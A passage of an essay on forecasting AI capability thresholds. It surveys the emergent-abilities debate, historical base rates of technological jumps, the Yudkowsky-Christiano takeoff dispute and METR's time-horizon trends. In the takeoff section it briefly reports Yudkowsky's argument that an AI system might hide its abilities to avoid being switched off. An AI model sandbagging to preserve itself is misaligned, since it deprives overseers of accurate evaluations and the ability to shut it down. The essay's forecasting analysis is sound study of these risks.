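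Their survey of BIG-Bench is harder to interpret. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled there appeared under two measures, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option highest. That would be strong evidence that the choice of measure produces the jumps if most BIG-Bench results used other measures, but these two may simply have been very common. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could appear by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations in which a researcher could find one.

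Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One kind of network compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When they replaced the average error with the share of photographs whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct photographs appeared abruptly. In other experiments, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on each character, but seemed to jump when scored only on whether they classified a whole set correctly. These experiments prove that a measure can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

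In public, Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly than the paper did. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quoted him as attributing the mirage only to "the programmers' choice of metric". Forecasters should rely on the paper's version. Its limitations section explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and says that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages.

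### Jumps that matter even if the measure makes them

An all-or-nothing measure is sometimes the right one. A thief who has nine digits of a ten-digit code right still can't open the safe, and a nearly working attack on a power station doesn't cut off the electricity. For harms like these, giving partial credit would make a forecaster's chart smoother, but the chart would no longer measure the harm. Schaeffer and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that the best measure depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

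A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it improves before the jump and that improvement reflects the ability itself. Wei and colleagues examined this a year before the mirage paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks that jumped, they measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. This probability rose with scale even among small models that scored no better than chance, which is consistent with the mirage argument. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the larger models also gave more probability to the wrong answers. They had mostly become less extreme in their predictions, and the gap between right and wrong answers widened only once models reached a certain size. A forecaster with the smooth chart would have seen steady progress without learning when the models would start to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

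Another smooth measure, the Brier score, has the same weakness. It adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model identifies the right answer better than chance. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, the jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared, but part of that smoothness could in principle have come from better-hedged guesses.

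### Abilities tied to training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tried to separate the effect of the measure from a real change. They trained more than thirty models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on twelve sets of tasks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size.

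Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight sets of tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were English and Chinese examinations and mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise.

For the two examination sets, Du and colleagues also used smooth measures. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but it remained no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving every option equal probability. This is the best evidence that an all-or-nothing measure can't explain every case. But Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, where compounding is an obvious candidate explanation because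 a single wrong step can spoil an answer.

Scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but gradually rather than in a jump, so a developer who tested often during training would have seen the ability while it was still weak. Before that point, however, the smooth measure gave no more warning than the strict one.

Loss still helps a forecaster who knows where the bend is. Developers can predict their next model's loss well, so if small models in a family show the loss at which an ability begins, they can work out how much more compute a model of another size would need to reach it. But a developer must first train at least one model past the bend to locate it, and the loss at the bend doesn't carry over to other families, because loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. Du and colleagues add that nothing guarantees further bends at larger scales. They did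 not study the effect of post-training.

Smaller experiments give similar results. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes models that learned to recall a sequence seen earlier in the input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of every size learned a given part of the skill at about the same loss. One part appeared at a loss of about 0.065, and a closely related part began to appear a little above 0.1. Since even two parts of one skill can have different thresholds, a threshold found for one task may not apply to similar tasks.

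### Abrupt changes in small models

Some thresholds follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The harder the problem, the more layers it needs. The paper offers this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage explanation, and for this problem the limit is real. But it applies to what a model can work out in a single pass. A model that writes down intermediate results can use its layers again for each one, so the limit is less relevant to present systems that reason at length before answering. When researchers can calculate such a limit in advance, it also helps them forecast the threshold.

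Chance can be a bigger obstacle. Before training, a developer sets a network's weights at random and shuffles the training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many small models to add numbers, varying only these random choices among models of the same size. They tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, some models did well and others poorly, with few in between. A researcher who followed one random setting from size to size could find either smooth improvement or a sudden jump. A jump appeared where a model that did poorly happened to be followed by one that did well.

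A forecaster can then extrapolate the share of training runs that end in the high group, which tends to grow smoothly with model size. But a developer usually trains its largest model only once, so even a perfect forecast can give only the probability that this run will end in the high group. If that probability is 10%, 30% and 60% at three successive sizes, the developer could see a jump at any of the three.

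*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the finding to language models and to the course of a single training run. The researchers trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten random starting points for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly at unpredictable moments, when the model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task. Such internal changes might be an early sign in larger models. But the models tested are tiny by present standards, and it is unclear how much chance would still matter in a model a thousand times larger.

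Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a jump under continuous measures. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. Around the 240th pass of training, the average length of its correct words rose quickly from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, although its loss kept falling smoothly. The average is a continuous number, but it includes only strings that exactly matched a word in the plays, so "yo" got no credit as a step towards "you". This all-or-nothing rule weakens the evidence for a jump. With one small collection of text and five training runs, the experiment also cannot distinguish a sudden reorganisation from steady gains compounding.

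Neither side of the debate has explained every case. Compounding and small tests account well for the arithmetic results, the most famous case, but not for the flat stretch in the examination scores or the split between training runs. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the re-scoring had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### What a forecaster should record

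Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using smooth measures for extrapolation, and large tests for anyone who prefers a strict measure. A forecaster judging a dangerous threshold needs both kinds of measure, because the smooth one shows how fast models are approaching the threshold and the strict one shows whether they could do the harm. An invented series of models attempting the 32-step break-in shows how the two work together. Each model makes 30% fewer errors per step than the one before.

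| Model | Success rate per step | Complete break-ins | Chance of at least one in 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75.0% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 4% |
| C | 87.8% | 1.5% | 27% |
| D (forecast) | 91.4% | 6% | 69% |
| E (forecast) | 94.0% | 14% | 95% |

If a developer gave each of the first three models fifty attempts and recorded only complete break-ins, it would probably see none from A or B and perhaps one from C, which would look like a lack of ability. The step scores show errors falling steadily, and the developer could use them to forecast that an attacker with twenty attempts would probably succeed using model D. That attacker's chance of success is the figure to compare with the threshold, and it passes 50% while complete break-ins are still rare.

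The forecast depends on steps and attempts being independent, so the developer should check it against the strict score each time. If the model completes far fewer break-ins than the step scores imply, one step is probably much harder than the rest, and the developer should track that step separately. If it completes more, its errors may come in clusters, or it may be correcting them. Clustering also makes repeated attempts less useful, since a model that misunderstands a target may fail against it all twenty times.

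Forecasters should report a zero on the strict score together with the number of attempts. If a model fails all of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, and after 300 failures, as high as 1%. On multiple-choice tests, forecasters should record how far the probability of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong ones, because the Brier score can improve while a model is still guessing. Testers on cyber ranges can already record how far a model gets and whether it finishes. For many other harms, someone must first break the task into steps that testers can score.

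## How often jumps have happened and how well forecasters have done

Before looking at the scores of current models, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is a rough estimate of how often progress of any kind jumps ahead of its trend. Someone who thinks one trend in three jumps at some point will interpret a steady line of past scores differently from someone who thinks one in a hundred does. The most useful collection of cases comes from AI Impacts, a research group that spent several years looking for sudden progress in the history of technology.

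### Progress that arrived a century early

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology scores 600 and has been improving by two points a year. Five years later, a new invention scores 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The group recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

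The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and twelve (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
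| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
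| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Turning this into a yearly chance is harder. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about a 0.1% chance in any one year. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and at that rate a field that sets a new record every two months would have about an 8% chance per year, which is 80 times higher. Counting by record seems closer to how AI progresses, since a jump needs a new system. However, the records in these trends were often many years apart, which allowed more time for a large improvement than the two months between records in such a field. The right figure for AI is probably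 between the two.

A bigger problem is that AI Impacts did not count jumps of only a few years. A neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) does not list AlexNet as a jump because it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. Yet a model that arrives two years early could leave a company badly unprepared if it needs five months to install its precautions. The AI Impacts base rate is therefore too low for this purpose in one respect.

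In another respect, the 32% figure is too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. The group therefore treats it as a loose upper bound for similar trends. An independent survey of fifty technologies found twelve big discontinuities, and its author assumed that about a third of those, or 8% of the sample, would also count as large and robust. Any analysis that borrows cases from AI Impacts has the same selection bias. A commenter raised this objection to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which drew heavily on the project.

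The results also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards a fixed date, better fits the British warship sizes that the group used for comparison. On that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

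### Why the jumps happened

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that could not affect a record until another limit was overcome. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could have crossed the Atlantic at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. When an aeroplane finally had the range to cross in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of improvement entered the record for crossing speed in one flight.

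Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one that could do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone charting rockets separately could have forecast this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds. An AI forecaster can likewise track abilities separately before they affect the result that matters. For example, a model might get much better at planning attacks while still failing every attack because it cannot recover from errors.

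In other cases, a jump had not happened sooner mainly because nobody had wanted the result enough. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was a poor weapon, and Grace suggests that Germany accepted its faults to frighten Parisians. The equivalent in AI would be a developer or government suddenly spending far more than anyone else thought worthwhile, which would be hard to predict from past scores.

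New science contributed to the nuclear and superconductor jumps. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as effective, but the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as effective as TNT. An investment of about $23 billion in 2018 money also contributed to the nuclear jump, as did a physical threshold, the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. In superconductivity, physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

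None of this shows that AI is especially prone to jumps. The two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps by AI Impacts' definition. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but it considers the question open.

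### The argument that there will be no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that even the people who make a breakthrough usually misjudge how near it is. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) recounts that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

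Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who say a breakthrough is "fifty years" away often mean only that they can't see how to achieve it, and this feels the same two years beforehand as fifty. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the timing depends on what the best-informed team knows. Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is with present tools. Yudkowsky asked how many years it takes for a neural network task that the whole research community could barely do to become one that a single graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five.

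The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but lets people leave without looking foolish. He expects no sign of AGI to do the same, because people will be able to dispute every sign. His argument concerns the second part of the recognition lag, the wait for people to accept the evidence.

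The historical examples also have a hindsight problem, because flight and fission are famous for having succeeded, and few people quote those who said "fifty years" about an invention that took fifty years or never came. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said it when it was true, but he has no count of the correct or mistaken forecasts, so the stories show that experts can be badly wrong but not how often. The Wright remark is also weak evidence of a considered forecast, since *If Anyone Builds It* calls it dejected and gives the figure as a thousand years.

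Fission also partly supports the other side. Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work, but his colleague Leo Szilard believed it would, and in 1939 Szilard wrote a letter to warn the American government. He couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years, but his warning was enough to start preparations even without a date.

A reader of the essay offered a model in which people would be surprised even if everyone forecast perfectly. In it, someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, so a forecaster who says "twenty" every time is perfectly calibrated but is off by nineteen before the final roll. But the same forecaster can say from the start that there is a 23% chance of a 1 within five rolls, and can prepare for it.

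Whether AI behaves like the die depends on the ability. If a threshold requires an insight nobody has had, a forecaster may learn nothing from how long the wait has been. If models approach it through measurable improvements, the chance of crossing it should rise as they get closer. Yudkowsky's claim would be weaker if experts' predicted dates regularly converged on the true one as an event approached, or if people agreed on a sign beforehand and then acted when it appeared. OpenAI came close to doing the latter in September 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, under a definition it had published the year before. However, that threshold is narrower than AGI, and OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged the result.

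### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects more warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so somebody builds it first. Since a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would itself transform the world, people would notice before the full version arrived. He predicts from this that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

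According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky replied that there was no slightly worse nuclear bomb to give warning of the real one. He also thinks progress could be smooth and still go unnoticed, because regulators might keep useful systems off the market, where they would have raised economic output, and a system might hide its abilities to avoid being switched off.

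They argued longest about chimpanzees and humans. Human brains have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, and humans gained language, mathematics and spacecraft. An earlier increase of similar size, between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, produced nothing comparable. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should already have made any easy change that would greatly increase it.

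This reply works well for useful abilities but is less reassuring about dangerous ones. No company tries to make its chatbot better at designing viruses, and Christiano accepts that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly. AI Impacts' data weakly support this concern, since jumps were more common in features such as size than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. However, the categories are loose, and several of the features were ship sizes or building heights, where one rich enthusiast can set a record. Dangerous skills also overlap with useful ones, so a company that optimises a model for programming is partly optimising it for breaking into computers.

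Yudkowsky and Christiano both chose their historical comparisons after the fact. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, while Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and world output. Such lists can settle little, because whether something counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Warships made many jumps of more than ten years' progress relative to an exponential curve, but none relative to a hyperbola. Yudkowsky points out that someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a measure that makes it look smooth.

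Christiano's prediction would be wrong if economic output doubled in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. Economists would confirm this only after the year was over, too late to serve as a warning. The prediction also has little bearing on narrower thresholds, since a model could help someone start an epidemic without having noticeably increased economic output.

### Could a capability jump without sudden effects?

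In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but deny that the economic effects would be sudden. Someone first has to turn a better method into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, largely because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades, because each improvement needed more driving on real roads, where errors can have serious consequences. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

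In a second 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor address thresholds directly by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. A bomb test shows at once that the world has changed. They argue that no level of AI capability would have that effect by itself, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would be no guide to what anyone should do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for effects that depend on widespread adoption. It is much weaker for deliberate harm, because an attacker does not need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and a single user may be enough. Attackers face delays too, such as getting laboratory equipment, and defenders can use the same models. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly put resilience at the centre of their policy for catastrophic risks. But whether defenders adopt a new tool before attackers do has to be assessed separately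 for each kind of harm, and can't be inferred from the history of factory electrification.

This comparison also involves some hindsight, because economists classed electricity, computers and the internet as general-purpose technologies only later. Their slow spread may also partly reflect the slow arrival of cheap motors, chips and cables, whereas people can use a language model on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that availability is not the same as use, and say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their view would be hard to defend if the share of work done with AI rose from a few per cent to a third in two or three years, across many industries.

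Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the questions that forecasters are asked. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers, had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition so weak that the forecast reveals little about AI's effects. Forecasting sites prefer such questions because everyone can agree on the result, so their track records mostly cover predictions of test scores.

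### The record of predictions

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) expresses the common view that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The record on test scores mostly supports this. In a 2021 contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at yearly intervals. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the best system scored 50.3%. On the MMLU examinations they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated the score on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered images, predicting about 70% when the result was 67%.

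The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a clearer test of forecasters. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*).

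A simple way to score such forecasts is to compare the probabilities that people gave to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so the result should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view was the more accurate one. Christiano had agreed beforehand to concede one "bit", the unit for a doubling. When Yudkowsky is compared with the superforecasters, the result shifts the odds in his favour by a factor of about seven. If no system had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.16. One result can't settle who forecasts better, since something with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times. The Olympiad result is also not fully independent of the MATH result, because both depend on how quickly language models improved at mathematics.

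A forecast's accuracy also depends on the exact milestone chosen. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. In 2025 both companies' systems won gold by solving five problems but failed the sixth, so someone who had treated "gold medal" and "hardest problem" as roughly the same milestone would have been wrong about one of them.

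The case closest to a dangerous threshold comes from a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. Most thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. Tests by SecureBio, which developed the virology test, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

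A model reached the danger sign these experts had chosen, and did so years earlier than they expected. If they stood by their estimate of 1.5%, the risk had already risen fivefold by their own account. They might instead decide that a written test was a poor sign of practical ability, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. In that case, they had not settled what the test meant before a model passed it.

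Forecasts of broader change have more often expected it too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, in which a method improves quickly but a profession changes slowly.

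The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system has moved both earlier and later. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the median was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, and treats the change as evidence that progress kept surprising people. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gave the median as 2031 in December 2024, but in July 2026 Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because no system has met Metaculus's definition. The sixteen-year shift between 2021 and 2023 suggests that the 2049 forecast was far less certain than a single date implied.

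Forecasts of AI progress can change greatly with the wording of the question, so a forecaster should not rely on one wording. A survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two major AI conferences in 2015 asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The survey asked others when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky takes this gap to mean that the respondents had no real model of future progress. A reader of his essay noted that the second group had first estimated dates for a series of individual occupations, and may have chosen a later date for all occupations to be consistent with those estimates.

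Judging forecasts by events that happened can also mislead. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as forecasters, using 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. When asked whether a described advance would occur, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. The dates they predicted were too late on average, by about five months for one model and three years for another.

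Part of that lateness comes from how the questions were selected. They cover only advances that had been published by March 2026, so a model's forecast of 2029 counts as late. Other advances that looked equally likely may not arrive until 2035, but the questions leave them out, so forecasts that were too early for them are never counted. The same problem affects any list of milestones that AI has passed. To measure a bias fairly, a forecaster has to write down the questions beforehand and include those where nothing happened. Yudkowsky came close to this when he asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and after a silence two of them offered answers.

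### Widening a forecast in both directions

A forecaster can use this record to correct a range that looks too precise. Suppose a trend suggests that a model will reach a threshold in 24 months, with an 80% range of 18 to 32 months. That range covers the scatter of past scores around the trend, but not the chance that the trend is the wrong guide. Suppose also that earlier forecasts of this kind came within a factor of two of the true wait about two-thirds of the time, which is kinder than the flight and virology cases would justify. If the two kinds of error are independent, and halving the wait is as likely as doubling it, the forecaster can combine their spreads on a logarithmic scale:

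σ = √(0.22² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.73.

The central estimate is still 24 months, but the 80% range then runs from about 9 to 61 months. The chance of crossing the threshold within a year rises from 0.1% to 17%, and the chance of taking more than four years rises by the same amount.

Moving the centre of a forecast needs a further reason, such as a consistent bias on similar questions. The results so far justify moving it somewhat earlier for tests with answers that anyone can check, especially in mathematics, with some allowance for how people select milestones. They justify moving it later for effects that depend on many people changing how they work. A dangerous threshold can involve both, as when a model masters the written part of a biological task long before anyone can use it to complete the laboratory part. Forecasting each part separately is then better than applying one correction to the whole.

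If the early end of the wider range is nine months away and precautions take five months to install, the people responsible have about four months to decide. Based on the late end, they may then have to keep those precautions running for more than four years before any model reaches the threshold.

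## Extrapolating a trend and noticing that it has broken

To forecast when models will reach a threshold, a forecaster usually plots each leading model's capability against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line. The forecaster fits the line that comes closest to the points, reads off the doubling time, and extends the line until it meets the threshold. If the best model has capability C, the threshold is T and the doubling time is d, the wait is

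d × log<sub>2</sub>(T/C).

Suppose the threshold is the ability to do hacking tasks that take an expert 32 hours, and the best model can now do two-hour tasks. The threshold is four doublings away, or 32 months if capability doubles every eight months. If the true threshold is 64 hours, the wait is eight months longer. If instead the threshold is right but the doubling time has fallen to four months, the wait is 16 months shorter. For a distant threshold, an error in the doubling time usually matters more than an error in the threshold.

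### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times in a harness, and METR fits a curve to the results:

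P = 1/(1 + (t/H)<sup>b</sup>).

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8.

The two horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Fitting the curve to those two numbers gives a b of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many very short tasks.

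If models failed only through independent errors that were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, partly because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

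Whether a forecast should use the 50% or the 80% horizon depends on the harm. A 50% success rate may be enough for a fraudster with many targets, but too low for an intruder who gets one attempt before being detected. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so choosing 80% mostly moves the forecast date later by a fixed amount. The gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if horizons double every four months. But a single model can improve on one horizon and not the other. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

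The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models covered most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes. Each doubling since then has probably required more improvement, so this unevenness can't explain why horizons have grown faster.

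In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. An error that changed all the times by the same factor would raise or lower the whole line without affecting the doubling time, but one that grew with task length would change the slope. The second kind of error is a real concern because METR has the fewest human timings for its longest tasks.

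### The latest doubling times

METR's first paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with more long tasks, and found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and should make the doubling time slightly longer.

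In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its separate series for hacking tasks. AISI also fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | |
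| METR, enlarged set of tasks, 50% | 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | |
| AISI, fit to METR's 80% horizons | late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.2 months | 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview included |
| AISI, hacking tasks, 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 if any one model is left out |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months | 3.8 to 5.8 |

AISI's range shows only that no single model determines the result. It does not cover errors in the human completion times or in the choice of tasks, so the true uncertainty is wider.

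The series agree more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours by METR's measure. A forecaster who sets a threshold at a 40-hour horizon therefore has to specify which test it refers to.

METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none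 of the designs useful.

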